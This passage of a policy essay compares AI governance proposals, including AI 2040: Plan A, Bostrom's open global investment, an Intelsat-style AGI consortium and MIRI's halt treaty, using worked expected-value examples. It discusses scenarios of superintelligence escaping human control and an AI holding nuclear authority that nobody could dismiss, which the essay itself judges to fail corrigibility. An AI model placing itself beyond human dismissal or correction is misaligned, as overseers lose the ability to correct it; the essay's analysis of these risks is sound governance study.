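Around 2040, once everyone is very confident that the AI systems are aligned, governments give them the final say over a few matters such as nuclear weapons. Presidents and party leaders continue to make ordinary policy. AI 2040: Plan A argues that, with trustworthy AI, the greatest remaining dangers come from people who might break the deal, seize power or start a war. An AI system that controlled the missiles could refuse an unjustified order to launch them.

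The system would offer little protection if a president could dismiss it whenever it refused an order, but if nobody could dismiss it, it would fail Rost's tests of corrigibility and non-domination, however kindly it behaved. "AI 2040: Plan A" relies on near-certainty about alignment, which would make the system safe but would not by itself make its rule legitimate.

Superintelligence follows soon after the handover, but Alexander says the authors chose this timing for the story. He would let the trusted systems wait until 2100 if they said they needed that long.

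### Why the plan can't take fifty years

The authors want to move slowly enough to solve alignment, but several constraints keep them from moving much more slowly.

The agreement might collapse. The START treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for decades, but Russia suspended its participation in the last one in 2023 and it expired in 2026. The United States left the nuclear deal with Iran little more than two years after it took effect. If Plan A had a 5% chance of collapsing each year, it would have a 60% chance of lasting ten years but only an 8% chance of lasting fifty.

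Computers and algorithms also improve. In the earlier example, a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations took about 32,000 H100 chips and 90 days. If better chips and methods halved the number of chips needed every year, an equivalent run would take about 31 chips after ten years. Inspectors could never find every group of 31 chips. Alexander adds that a long delay would leave people exposed to other dangers that advanced AI might reduce, such as engineered pandemics and nuclear war.

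The remaining constraint is the 1.5% of computing power that the two governments can't find. AI 2040 assumes that China will hide as much computing power as possible and use it to train dangerous military AI. By the paper's calculation, this project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, so the plan has to finish its work in about that time.

A rough calculation shows where such a figure could come from. In the story, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029 (one H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100 chip), and about half of them are used for AI research. AI 2040: Plan A estimates that ten times as much computing power makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. Suppose an explosion would take one year on the 100 million H100-equivalents used for research, and the same rule holds for smaller projects. A hidden project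 with 1/r as much computing power as the open projects would then need about r<sup>0.7</sup> years.

| Hidden H100-equivalents | Share of the world's total | Advantage of open research (r) | Time the hidden project needs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 500,000 | 0.25% | 200 times | About 41 years |
| 1.5 million | 0.75% | 67 times | About 19 years |
| 3 million | 1.5% | 33 times | About 12 years |

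The 1.5% figure is close to a worst case. A reader's comment on *Additional research for Plan A* quotes the plan's estimate of how much computing power China could get without giving the United States clear evidence. It gives 80% confidence that a competent effort begun a year before the deal could get between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power. The middle estimate is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, and one branch of the story uses 500,000.

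The answer depends heavily on the starting assumptions. If the explosion would take three months on the open research chips instead of a year, the largest hidden project would need only about three years. It would need a little over two years if better algorithms helped it as much as ten times the chips would. A government could steal or copy such algorithms, but it can't copy chips, so AI 2040: Plan A restricts algorithms and lets the number of chips grow.

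Some readers worry that a small hidden team might discover a completely new method. An author replied in the comments on *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* that sudden improvements that work with far less computing power have been rare. That is reasonable evidence against such a discovery within a few years, but weaker evidence against one during a decade in which billions of expert-level AI systems are doing research.

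"AI 2040: Plan A" puts a hidden project's chance of victory below 10%, because the project would have to both stay secret and move fast enough. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog objected that China would still benefit, because the deal slows the United States down. But China gets that benefit by signing, without cheating, so it should cheat only if the expected gain from the hidden project is worth the risk of losing the deal.

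### The plan as a floor

Kokotajlo told Alexander that Plan A is meant as a minimum standard for other proposals. When a politician proposes a ban on data centres, weaker safety rules to compete with China, or a job retraining programme, voters should ask where the proposal eventually leads and whether that is at least as good as Plan A. If it isn't, they should demand something better. Alexander also cites Milton Friedman's view that major political change happens in a crisis and favours whoever has a plausible plan ready.

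*Additional research for Plan A* makes the fair point that nobody has publicly worked through any other plan in comparable detail, so the other plans may have difficulties that haven't come to light. It encourages others to write rival scenarios, including some for less desirable plans that governments might adopt more easily.

The floor is a useful test of ambition because it helps readers ask what a smaller proposal leaves out. A supporter of job retraining, for example, should be able to say what happens if AI systems can soon do the new jobs too. But the floor is a poor way to choose between policies because, as Sen argued, people should compare the options they have. Suppose Plan A would be worth 90 points if governments carried it out, and a modest law on chip tracking would be worth 50. A voter who rejected the law because 50 is less than 90 would be comparing something Congress might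 pass next year with something that probably won't happen.

### Whether the United States would choose it

AI 2040: Plan A depends on American leaders believing by 2028 that superintelligence is near and that they can't deal with it separately from China. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement thinks most politicians see superintelligence and China as unrelated subjects. He also asks why an American government that feared the AI companies wouldn't simply take them over, since it has the legal powers to do so and many voters dislike the companies.

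AI 2040: Plan A does not propose nationalisation. Replying to Krier, its authors pointed out that the president could already take control of a company under the Defense Production Act. That helps rebut the charge that the plan would give the state new powers, but it also means that a frightened president would have a quicker option than ten years of joint regulation.

One author accepts in *Additional research for Plan A* that the plan probably won't happen, because it depends on the United States changing course. He expects political will to grow as the effects of AI become larger, though perhaps too late. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Zvi Mowshowitz points to the pandemic. In January 2020 almost nobody expected governments to close most businesses and hand out trillions of dollars, but they did so within months. The example shows that a crisis can make drastic policies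 possible. Plan A also needs governments to choose those policies well, which the example doesn't show they would do.

According to Rodriguez and Cox, the plan's authors put the chance that governments adopt Plan A or something like it at 5% to 20%. Even if governments do, Kokotajlo sees about a 15% chance of total catastrophe, which he compares to Russian roulette, but he thinks the alternatives are worse. If the chance of catastrophe would otherwise be 50%, each percentage point that campaigners added to the chance of adoption would reduce the overall risk by 0.35 points. If the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive, that reduction would save 28 million lives on average, so a low chance of adoption is a weak reason not to try.

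Kokotajlo now thinks adoption should begin with the United States regulating its own companies and then inviting China to match it. He argues that Chinese progress depends largely on American progress, so slowing American companies would also slow China. This would make the plan easier to start, because the first step would need only one government. But the president in the story makes a deal because analysts insist that if the United States slowed down alone, China would overtake it. Kokotajlo's new approach works only if those analysts are mostly wrong.

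### Whether China would agree and the deal would hold

*AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* points out that two governments can see each other's data centres and still disagree about who should have more of them. Other critics think China would accept equality with the United States but never a permanent American lead, which American leaders would insist on keeping. If so, no terms would satisfy both countries. Krier adds that *AI 2040* doesn't say what happens to Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips.

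Plan A answers that China's present position is terrible and will get worse as American models improve. This gives China a reason to want some deal, but it doesn't explain why the United States would accept this one. Plan A can avoid that question because it assumes that America is wise. A less idealised president would have to tell voters that the country was giving up most of its lead over its main rival.

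*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that the two countries can destroy each other's data centres but have no procedure for settling a dispute before it comes to that. The critic asks whether they are supposed to have a Cuban missile crisis regularly. One of the plan's authors replied in the comments that the team had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better proposal, and that even a loose arrangement would be a great improvement on the present. That may be true, but the plan covers government in much less detail than chips, and Dafoe wanted an ideal design to settle exactly this kind of constitutional detail.

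Davidson raises the most serious technical objection, which is that the growing stock of chips would make an intelligence explosion much faster if one began. He compares the chips to dry tinder piled up inside a city while people hold back a fire outside it. In the scenario, computing power grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. By the scenario's own rule, an intelligence explosion would then be about 25 times faster in 2033 and 600 times faster in 2040. If it would have taken a year without the deal, it would take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. Any country that feared a rival's sudden intelligence explosion would be tempted to start one first.

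A reader replied under *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* that more chips can't speed up everything. If an experiment takes a week to produce a result, researchers still have to wait a week. This makes an explosion in a single day hard to believe. But an explosion that took two months would leave governments much less time to respond than one that took a year.

"AI 2040: Plan A" proposes to counter this danger by threatening to destroy data centres, but Davidson doubts that the threat would work. A country would have to detect the violation and destroy the chips within days, perhaps against troops sent to defend them. It would also have to be willing to attack. Under nuclear deterrence, a country holds back because the other side would retaliate. By the same logic, China would not destroy American data centres if the United States would then destroy China's.

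Destruction could also leave the victim of cheating in a weaker position. Both countries keep some chips in storage, in the proportions they had before the deal. If China carried out its threat in 2040 and the United States retaliated, China would go from having more than half as much computing power as the United States to having a tenth as much. Both would also have to destroy the factories and robots that could quickly replace the chips, and by then those factories and robots make up most of the economy. Davidson suggests that highly reliable AI systems could carry out the threat without human approval. That would make the threat more believable, but a false alarm could then lead to the destruction of most of both economies.

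Davidson would instead have governments start by stopping the growth in chips while slowly allowing better software. They could add chips later if this went badly, whereas a government that had built thousands of data centres would be very reluctant to destroy them. This is a good application of the argument that reformers should be wary of steps they can't reverse. The proposal's main weakness is that better software would leak to hidden projects. In the calculation above, a tenfold gain from software cut the largest project's time from 12 years to little more than two.

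The choice between the two versions therefore depends on whether hidden projects or an open collapse is more likely. Davidson leans towards starting with software but isn't sure, and "AI 2040: Plan A" lists a version that mainly limits chips among its ideas for further study. Davidson also worries that Plan A would leave China much stronger if the deal failed, but he thinks the plan reduces the risk of an AI takeover more than it raises the risk of Chinese domination.

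### Concentration of power

Krier thinks AI 2040 gives too much weight to the danger from powerful companies and too little to the danger from powerful states. He objects to monitoring devices in data centres and to officials deciding which research to allow. He thinks the inspections would reveal that a government had broken the deal but not that it was abusing its own citizens. The technologist Ramez Naam accepts that the plan is meant to prevent tyranny, but he considers its proposals deeply authoritarian and contrary to the spirit of the American constitution's protections for speech and privacy.

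"AI 2040: Plan A" replies that the American government can already look inside data centres. The plan would let the public and other countries see what the government sees, and more companies and countries would have advanced AI. This is a good answer about the power to watch AI companies, but it is less convincing about the power to stop them, because a permanent agency with inspectors and a daily routine is easier to misuse than an emergency law that presidents rarely invoke. Full transparency would also depend on what the Chinese state allowed its own public to see.

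Under Plan A, a few governments could each stop nearly everyone's AI, including their own. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, finds this less dangerous than a system in which they could cut off their opponents and exempt themselves.

### If AI progress is slower

Many critics don't expect superintelligence soon. The journalist Timothy Lee finds the scenario so implausible that he hardly knows where to begin. Mowshowitz thinks such critics are wrong about AI but right to oppose the plan given what they believe, since it would impose real burdens to prevent a danger they don't expect.

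Slower economic change would weaken the case for the plan less than slower AI progress would. If companies took twenty years to adopt expert-level AI, the dividend would be far smaller and the plan less popular, but governments would have the same reasons to limit dangerous training. If AI progress stopped well below expert level, governments would have restricted research, moved data centres abroad and disrupted an industry for nothing.

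Buterin doesn't know which world he is in, so he suggests that the two camps agree on a test in advance. They could list alarming events, such as unemployment above 25% or an engineered super-pandemic, and promise to take a slowdown much more seriously if enough of them happened by a certain date. Both sceptics and worried people could accept this because each camp expects the test to support its view. Mowshowitz likes the idea but doubts that anyone would keep the promise, because AI developers have already passed several supposed warning signs with barely a pause. The test would also be useless if the first clear sign came too late for governments to act.

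### Parts worth having alone

Greenblatt thinks the plan would do a lot of good even if governments carried it out partially or badly. In his view, verification and very strong transparency would be very useful by themselves. Boaz Barak of OpenAI, who disagrees with some of the plan, praised its emphasis on sharing information and spreading access instead of restricting the best models to laboratories, governments and chosen partners.

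Research transparency has advantages that don't depend on China. Outside scientists could check a company's safety claims, and the public could learn what values developers train into systems that millions of people use. A single country could require much of this by law.

But the theory of the second best applies here too. In the full plan, companies publish their algorithms while regulators decide which ones anyone may use. If a government required publication without limiting use, it could give every rival and hidden project the best methods and speed up the race. A government adopting only part of the plan could more safely start by requiring companies to publish their safety tests and the values they train into their models, while keeping the most powerful new training methods confidential until it could check who was using them.

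Kokotajlo's list of smaller measures avoids most of this problem. It includes tracking chips, protecting whistleblowers, building expertise in government and limiting the share of computing power that companies use for research. The limit could be 20%, for example, with the other 80% serving customers. If a company with 1 million chips used half of them for research, this limit would cut its research chips from 500,000 to 200,000. By the authors' rule, that would slow an intelligence explosion at the company to a little more than half its speed.

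## Proposals that give up part of the ideal for a better chance of adoption

Plan A would need years of commitment from two rival governments, and it says they probably won't try it. Campaigners with limited time and influence may do more good by supporting a weaker design that is more likely to be adopted.

### The break-even ratio

Suppose a strong design has a probability p<sub>S</sub> of adoption and would do an amount of good V<sub>S</sub> if governments adopted it. For a weak design, the figures are p<sub>W</sub> and V<sub>W</sub>. The weak design is the better one to support if

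p<sub>W</sub> × V<sub>W</sub> > p<sub>S</sub> × V<sub>S</sub>, which means p<sub>W</sub>/p<sub>S</sub> > V<sub>S</sub>/V<sub>W</sub>.

A weak design that would do a third as much good as a strong one is the better proposal only if governments are more than three times as likely to adopt it.

In an invented example, two rival states face a 20% chance of catastrophe without any agreement. A joint inspectorate would reduce this to 2%, and a promise to notify each other before large training runs would reduce it to 14%. The reductions are 18 and 6 percentage points, so the break-even ratio is 3, meaning that notification is the better choice if it is more than three times as likely to be adopted. If the inspectorate has a 10% chance of adoption and notification has a 40% chance, the expected reductions in risk are 1.8 and 2.4 points, and campaigners should choose notification.

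Both values count only the improvement over having no agreement. Someone who instead compared the chances of avoiding catastrophe under each treaty, 98% and 86%, would get a break-even ratio of only 1.14 and settle for the weaker treaty far too easily.

One fault in the formula is that it treats the probabilities as fixed, although they depend partly on what campaigners ask for. Suppose governments that refuse the inspectorate have a 30% chance of offering notification as a compromise. Asking for the inspectorate is then worth 1.8 + 0.9 × 0.3 × 6, or about 3.4 points, which is more than the 2.4 points from asking for notification. But if the larger demand makes the campaigners look unrealistic and the chance of a compromise falls below 11%, asking for notification is worth more.

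The formula also ignores how adopting the weaker design affects the chance of adopting the stronger one later. Suppose a crisis in a few years would give the inspectorate a 50% chance of adoption, provided the states had no treaty by then. Waiting would be worth 9 points on average, compared with 6 for notification now. Notification would still be the better choice if the inspectorate kept more than a 25% chance of later adoption, but not if notification convinced both governments that they had dealt with the problem. This calculation leaves out the danger while the states wait, which is a reason for adopting notification now.

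### Open global investment

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes a model very close to present arrangements. One or more companies develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work about as well as people can. People and governments worldwide may buy shares in these companies. Even strategic rivals could invest, perhaps up to 20% for any one country.

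The host government, probably that of the United States, would regulate the companies. It could block a dangerous product, vet staff or halt work on more advanced models until the companies met its safety standards. But it would promise not to nationalise them, single them out for punitive taxes or force foreigners to sell their shares.

Governments may break such promises when the stakes are high, so Bostrom suggests ways to make breaking them harder. A company could keep some of its data centres and intellectual property abroad. As in Plan A, its American data centres could also need regular permission from abroad to keep running. The company could set the rules so that any two-thirds of the countries could stop these data centres, but no single country could.

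Bostrom describes the model as "basically the status quo", which he considers an advantage. Alphabet and Meta already sell shares to the public. Private investors would provide most of the money, and the companies' leaders would have little reason to object. By contrast, a national project like the Manhattan Project or an international laboratory like CERN would need large public budgets and a new organisation, and would threaten the companies that now lead the field.

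He also argues that American law protects shareholders better than it protects treaty partners. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes property, and foreign owners can sue. But Congress can override a treaty by passing a later law. During the Second World War, Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that their countries would keep cooperating on atomic energy after the war, but in 1946 the McMahon Act cut Britain off from technology it had helped develop.

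This is a good argument for British or Japanese investors, but it is much weaker for Chinese ones because, as Bostrom acknowledges, the United States has laws that allow it to freeze foreign assets in a security crisis. This is a serious weakness, since Chinese investors' confidence would do most to calm a race.

The model's closeness to the present also limits its value. If companies will sell shares and governments will regulate them anyway, adopting the model changes little, so V<sub>W</sub> is small even if p<sub>W</sub> is high. Bostrom answers that the model may matter more as a reason to reject steps in the wrong direction, above all nationalisation. That is reasonable if nationalisation is a serious prospect and would be worse, but it means that open global investment is mostly a way to keep things from getting worse.

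#### Fairness

Americans are about 4.2% of the world's population, and an American national project would give everyone else no ownership and no vote. Bostrom compares ownership of such a project with share ownership worldwide using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has an equal share and close to 1 when one person has everything. If Americans owned the project in equal shares and nobody else owned any, the coefficient would be 1 − 0.042, or about 0.96. He estimates that the coefficient for share ownership worldwide is 0.90 to 0.92.

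Both figures are very high, and the comparison depends on which alternative project is considered. A project owned equally by the citizens of several countries that together have a tenth of the world's population would score 0.90, the same as the global stock market. People in poor countries would have very little influence under open global investment. Bostrom calls this unfortunate but says they would have even less in a national project. Governments, charities and pension funds could also buy shares for them, and taxes would spread some of the profits.

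An investor's share of the profits may also be very different from their share of control. Bostrom imagines three classes of stock with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes per share, though he says these numbers are only illustrative and that ideally both profits and votes would be widely spread. If the public held 900 million shares with one vote each and the founders held 1 million shares with 1,000 votes each, the founders would receive about 0.1% of the profits but have 53% of the votes.

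#### Safety and the main objections

Open ownership does nothing by itself to make AI systems safe. Bostrom leaves that to regulators but recognises that they may be too slow if AI improves very quickly. He compares the problem to a military campaign, which commanders can't run by issuing regulations. He suggests placing officials inside the companies or creating a board to monitor the companies continuously. He takes no position on whether there should be one company or several. A single company could pause at a dangerous point without a domestic rival overtaking it, while several would limit one another's power but might race.

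China would probably keep building its own systems even if it owned part of an American company. Bostrom expects only that investing might make it hurry a little less. Like the windfall clause, shareholding gives the loser of a race something to gain if a rival wins safely, but it doesn't protect the loser from what the rival might do next.

A reader of Bostrom's paper objected that accepting the model would mean approving a huge reward for founders and early investors who made the world more dangerous. The reader had turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic when it was worth $1 billion, to avoid encouraging another AI company. Bostrom replied that governments should hesitate to punish people retroactively for investing under existing rules. He said governments could still add, for example, a 10% tax on gains above a trillion dollars, but a tax near 100% would amount to confiscation and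 be incompatible with the model.

Another reader pointed out that investors have a financial reason not to criticise the company or lobby for rules that would lower its value. This is probably the most serious objection, because it concerns the mechanism the model relies on. Bostrom wants political and economic elites to own shares so that they will oppose confiscation, but they would also lose money if a regulator halted a training run for a year. A legislature full of shareholders might keep its promise to respect property but fail to use the safety powers the model leaves it.

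### An AGI project modelled on Intelsat

Allied governments could own and run an AGI project with the United States, instead of buying shares in companies that it regulates. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) bases this idea on Intelsat, the consortium that built the first global network of communications satellites.

In the early 1960s the United States had the technology and money to build a global communications satellite network alone. It chose to work with partners mainly because it was competing with the Soviet Union for influence in developing countries, and a purely American system might have hurt its chances. It also wanted to prevent a monopoly by the telephone company AT&T. In 1962 Congress created a company to manage the work, and in 1964 the United States signed interim agreements with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia. By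 1969 the network covered every inhabited continent.

Votes depended on how much each member used international telephones. This gave the United States about 60%, and the rules guaranteed it would always have more than half. But important decisions also needed another 12.5% of the votes, so the Americans had to win over at least some Europeans. For some of these decisions, the requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Japan and Australia together had exactly that share, so Europe could delay those decisions but not block them forever.

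The allies accepted an unequal deal because they couldn't build a competing system and because the United States promised to renegotiate. Permanent agreements took effect in 1973 and limited the American share of votes to 40%. In effect, the United States accepted less control later in return for speed, and for more control while the members made the basic technical decisions.

#### The proposed terms

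Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) bases a draft treaty on this history. Five of its nine proposed founding members are the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence. The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, would join because they supply essential parts of the chip industry. Taiwan would not be a founder, which might make it easier for China to join later.

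| Who holds the equity | Share |
| --- | --- |
| United States | 52% |
| The other eight founders together | 15% |
| Countries that stop training frontier models, half divided equally and half by population | 10% |
| Later members, including companies | 23% |

The United States could decide most matters alone. Major decisions, such as which values to train into the models and when to release them, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The nine founders together would have 67% of the votes, barely enough, so if one dissented, the others would need votes from outside the group. Any four founders could also block a major decision.

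These limits on American power depend on how the treaty allocates votes. Companies could buy equity but would have no votes. If they bought the whole 23% and the treaty divided all the votes among the remaining owners, the American share would rise to 52/77, or 67.5%. The United States could then meet the two-thirds requirement alone, and only the founders' separate vote would restrain it. The treaty should therefore fix the American share of votes at 52%.

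Forethought also proposes physical safeguards. Half the data centres would be outside the United States, and every founder would have a switch that could shut the project down. If the technology allows, the project would encrypt each model's weights and divide them among the founders, so that nobody could use the model unless two-thirds agreed. These measures are meant to guard against the kind of betrayal that Britain suffered in 1946, although a founder might still copy a model while it was running.

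#### Whether the United States would join

The draft gives the United States cheaper access to money, foreign researchers and a secure supply of chips. American allies also have more to threaten it with than they had in 1964. The Netherlands, for example, could refuse to supply ASML's lithography machines, which print the most advanced chips and which no American company can replace. Forethought admits many such threats look unlikely today, but expects governments to behave very differently if they come to believe superintelligence is near.

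The stronger position of the allies could also slow the negotiations. Intelsat came together in two years partly because Europe had no good alternative. Forethought notes other differences. AGI has far more military value than communications satellites, so American export laws might prevent the sharing of technical information, and governments know much less about AI development than they knew about satellites. American leaders also needed foreign countries to accept ground stations, because a global network could not exist without them. A country with enough chips would need much less foreign help to build AGI.

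The draft is openly unfair to most of the world, and Forethought defends it as possibly the only feasible way to get any meaningful international control. Forethought says less about the two rival states. China could join later, but it would have to stop training frontier models and accept a project that its main rival largely controlled. If it refused, the race would continue. Forethought proposes building a larger lead by funding training runs three or ten times as large as companies would otherwise attempt, then using that lead to slow down at the most dangerous points. This could work if China were far behind, but it could also bring AGI forward and persuade China to hurry.

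Bostrom thinks open global investment would be quicker to set up than an Intelsat for AGI and would need less public money. He also concedes that an official project might seem more legitimate, and that other countries might prefer it because the United States could tax a company's profits more easily than another government's. The choice depends partly on whom one fears. An Intelsat-style consortium gives allied governments some power to stop the United States, while open investment limits governments in general and leaves more control with companies.

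### Non-proliferation, verification or monopoly

Neither proposal offers rivals much reason to stop. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) compares regimes that would apply to the military work of powerful states. It classifies them by who enforces the rules and by whether the rules cover AI's development, spread or use.

The easiest rules to adopt are those that scientists and companies set for themselves. In 1975, biologists met at Asilomar in California and agreed on safety measures for experiments that combine DNA from different organisms. Most researchers followed them, and the work continued more safely. But professional disapproval works only on people who care about it, and it did not stop a scientist from later creating gene-edited babies. Emery-Xu and colleagues think such norms will often be insufficient for AI because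 the rewards for taking risks are too large. They find national rules more promising, but less so when countries compete by lowering their standards.

That leaves three main international regimes.

| Regime | How it would work for AI | Main advantage | Main difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Non-proliferation with rules on use | States that have the most capable AI keep it from spreading and agree how to use it | It has a strong precedent in nuclear weapons | Software is easy to copy, and leading states may still develop dangerous systems |
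| Verification | States or an international body check limits on development and use | It covers more of the risks | Great powers have not accepted such intrusive inspections |
| International monopoly | One organisation controls the most advanced AI | It needs less intrusive monitoring | States may lose some of their sovereignty |

One state or company could also get so far ahead that it dominates the rest, without anyone designing a regime. Emery-Xu and colleagues consider this plausible and ethically worrying.

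They conclude that it is too soon to tell which of the three regimes is most feasible, because the answer depends on facts that nobody yet knows. Non-proliferation looks best if the main danger is that terrorists or reckless governments will acquire AI, and developers can protect their models from theft. It would do little to prevent an accident in the leading state's own laboratory. Verification would address that danger, but some military AI may be impossible to inspect without ruining it. A cyber weapon, unlike a bomb, loses most of its value once a rival knows about it.

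A monopoly is easier to maintain if the leader's advantage grows with time. A developer with better AI may use it to improve the next system and attract more customers, whose money pays for further improvements. If an international project had such a lead, rivals would need years to catch up, so it would matter less if inspectors missed some early signs of cheating. If cheap methods let newcomers catch up in a few months, the project would need very strict monitoring to keep its monopoly.

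Refusing to choose among the three regimes has practical consequences. Suppose exactly one will prove feasible, and each is equally likely. A project that adds 5 points of safety under only one regime would add about 1.7 points on average, while a project that adds 2 points under all three would add 2. A government that can't tell which regime will work should therefore look for steps that are useful in any of them.

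Tracking chips from the factory to the data centre is a good example, and Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest it as one way to use the narrow supply chain. It would support non-proliferation by making smuggling harder, help inspectors decide where to look, and help a monopoly detect new competitors. They also see an argument for giving users access to the most capable models only through an online interface, which leaves fewer copies to steal, inspect or recover. Both steps are easier while private companies lead the technology's development, because a government can fine a company that breaks the law but cannot fine another state.

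### Strengthening existing bodies

More modestly still, *Global AI governance* (Roberts, Hine and colleagues, 2024) recommends strengthening the existing collection of institutions that deal with AI rather than making a new central body the priority. These institutions include the United Nations, the OECD (a group of mostly wealthy countries) and bodies that set technical standards. Scholars call such a loose collection a regime complex, and the paper describes the one for AI as weak.

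Critics of creating a new international body for AI give two kinds of reasons. Rival governments regard AI as a source of power and don't trust each other to keep agreements. International organisations also work badly because they have more members than before, harder problems and overlapping duties. A new body would not remove the rivalry, and it could add to the overlap. If several organisations write standards for AI, companies can choose whichever standards suit them best.

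The usual models for a new body were also slow to become effective. States founded the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1957, but it gained substantial powers only after they concluded the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which summarises climate research for governments, grew out of decades of cooperation among scientists. Roberts and colleagues add that a central AI agency would need wide powers over private companies, which would have strong commercial reasons to capture it.

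Existing bodies also have serious faults. All 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's educational and scientific organisation, adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI in 2021, but fewer than a quarter had worked with UNESCO on the proposed policy tools by early 2023. The G20 countries all support fairness in AI, but China and the European Union interpret it very differently for facial recognition. Roberts and colleagues therefore want closer coordination and an expert body whose findings others can use. They propose the OECD as a stopgap, perhaps with a mandate from the G20 so that countries outside Europe and North America would accept its work.

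Some of this has happened. The Global Partnership on AI, which they criticised for achieving little, merged its work with the OECD's in July 2024. Britain's AI Safety Institute (renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025), which they doubted other countries would accept, provided the secretariat for the *International AI Safety Report*. This review by experts from about 30 countries first appeared in full in January 2025. The Council of Europe opened its convention on AI and human rights for signature in September 2024, and the United States and the European Union both signed. The convention binds countries that ratify it but exempts national security.

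In August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly created two new institutions, a 40-member scientific panel and an annual dialogue on AI governance. They followed a report by an advisory body that Roberts and colleagues had hoped would improve coordination. Bostrom used the same report to show how far international proposals were from establishing any real power over AGI. Also in 2025, the United States announced that it would leave UNESCO at the end of 2026.

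Existing bodies have become better at collecting evidence, as Roberts and colleagues hoped, but none of them can inspect a data centre or stop a training run. Shared evidence can't replace an agreement between the two rival states, though it may make one easier to reach.

Roberts and colleagues take encouragement from climate policy, where cities, companies and states made progress through separate commitments after governments failed to reach a strong agreement at Copenhagen in 2009. The precedent is less encouraging now that the United States has left the Paris Agreement for a second time. It is also a doubtful model for superintelligence. A city that cuts its carbon emissions does some good whatever other cities do, but if one company builds an AI system that nobody can control, the other companies' restraint may achieve nothing.

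### When a weaker deal may be worth nothing

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that has warned about superintelligence for two decades, rejects such compromises. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which its technical governance team published in 2025, proposes a halt led by the United States and China. MIRI regards this as the minimum. It believes nobody can yet make superintelligence safe, so a weaker deal under which somebody still builds it would also end in catastrophe.

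MIRI's draft agreement would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a hundredth of California's threshold for frontier models. Owners would have to move any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s into monitored data centres. Sixteen H100s would need about five years to reach the training limit. Like Plan A, the draft would also restrict research into more efficient training. People could go on using existing AI systems. MIRI acknowledges that governments don't yet have the political will for such an agreement.

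Whether MIRI is right to ask for so much depends on how safety changes as rules become stricter. The table uses invented figures and assumes a 40% chance of catastrophe without any agreement. In one case safety rises gradually as rules tighten, and in the other almost nothing short of a halt helps. The expected reduction in risk is the chance that a proposal is adopted multiplied by how much it would reduce risk if adopted.

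| Design | Chance of adoption | Reduction in risk if safety rises gradually | Expected reduction | Reduction in risk if there is a threshold | Expected reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reporting rules | 60% | 6 points | 3.6 points | 0 points | 0 points |
| Limit on the largest training runs | 25% | 16 points | 4.0 points | 1 point | 0.25 points |
| Complete halt | 5% | 36 points | 1.8 points | 36 points | 1.8 points |

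Two people can agree on every proposal's chance of adoption and still give opposite advice, because they may disagree about how much safety partial measures provide. If safety rises gradually as rules get stricter, campaigners should support the limit, and even reporting rules are twice as good as trying for a halt. If rules add little safety until they reach a threshold of strictness, only a halt is worth much effort, despite its small chance of adoption.

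Someone unsure which case is true can average their outcomes, weighted by her confidence in each case. With these numbers, trying for a halt is best if she is more than 59% confident in the threshold. If the chance of a halt were 10% instead of 5%, she would need to be only 11% confident, so a small disagreement about politics can matter as much as a large one about technology.

The argument for a threshold is strongest when the risk is superintelligence escaping human control. If a misaligned system could defeat every attempt to stop it, people could not correct the mistake afterward. Building it three years later helps only if people use those years to solve the problem. A limit on training runs may also stop working as methods improve.

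Partial measures seem to help more with other dangers. Better security prevents some thefts of dangerous models, and each theft prevented may save lives. A hotline can stop one crisis even if it can't stop them all. Even with superintelligence, a three-year delay could give researchers time to find a flaw in a training method, or allow a smaller accident to change political opinion. Someone who thinks alignment is difficult but that researchers are making progress should value delay much more than MIRI does.

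Even if only a sufficiently strict agreement would prevent catastrophe, that doesn't justify an extreme demand unless people have some idea how strict is enough. Suppose there are ten levels of strictness, and each is equally likely to be the lowest that prevents catastrophe. Each additional level adds 10 percentage points to the chance that the agreement is strict enough. The agreement will either prevent catastrophe or fail to, but its expected benefit rises steadily with strictness, so a moderate agreement is worth something. To justify an extreme demand, MIRI needs to show that the level needed is probably near the top of the scale. Its best argument is that nobody knows how to control superintelligence, so rules that only make developers more careful would not be enough.

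Someone who believes in a high threshold can still support some smaller measures. A register of chips might not save anyone by itself, but a halt would need one. If setting it up raised the chance of a halt from 5% to 8%, it would reduce the expected risk by about 1.1 percentage points in the example. The proposals of Bostrom and Forethought look much worse from this position, because open global investment would give more people a reason to keep AI companies growing, and an Intelsat for AGI would fund larger training runs with the declared aim of eventually building superintelligence.

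## Planning for several levels of cooperation as political limits change

Even a complete halt would need smaller steps first. Dafoe put off the question of how to sequence them until researchers had an ideal design. But a planner has to choose the first step now, without knowing how much cooperation will be possible when the later steps are due.

### Working backwards from the ideal

One way to choose is to start with the institution people want and work out what must be in place before it can open. A joint inspectorate for the two rival states would need a treaty. Suppose neither legislature will ratify one until engineers have tested the inspection equipment and officials have a register of large data centres. Officials can't start the register until the states agree on what counts as a large data centre. The definition takes 6 months, the register 12, the equipment 24 and ratification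 6.

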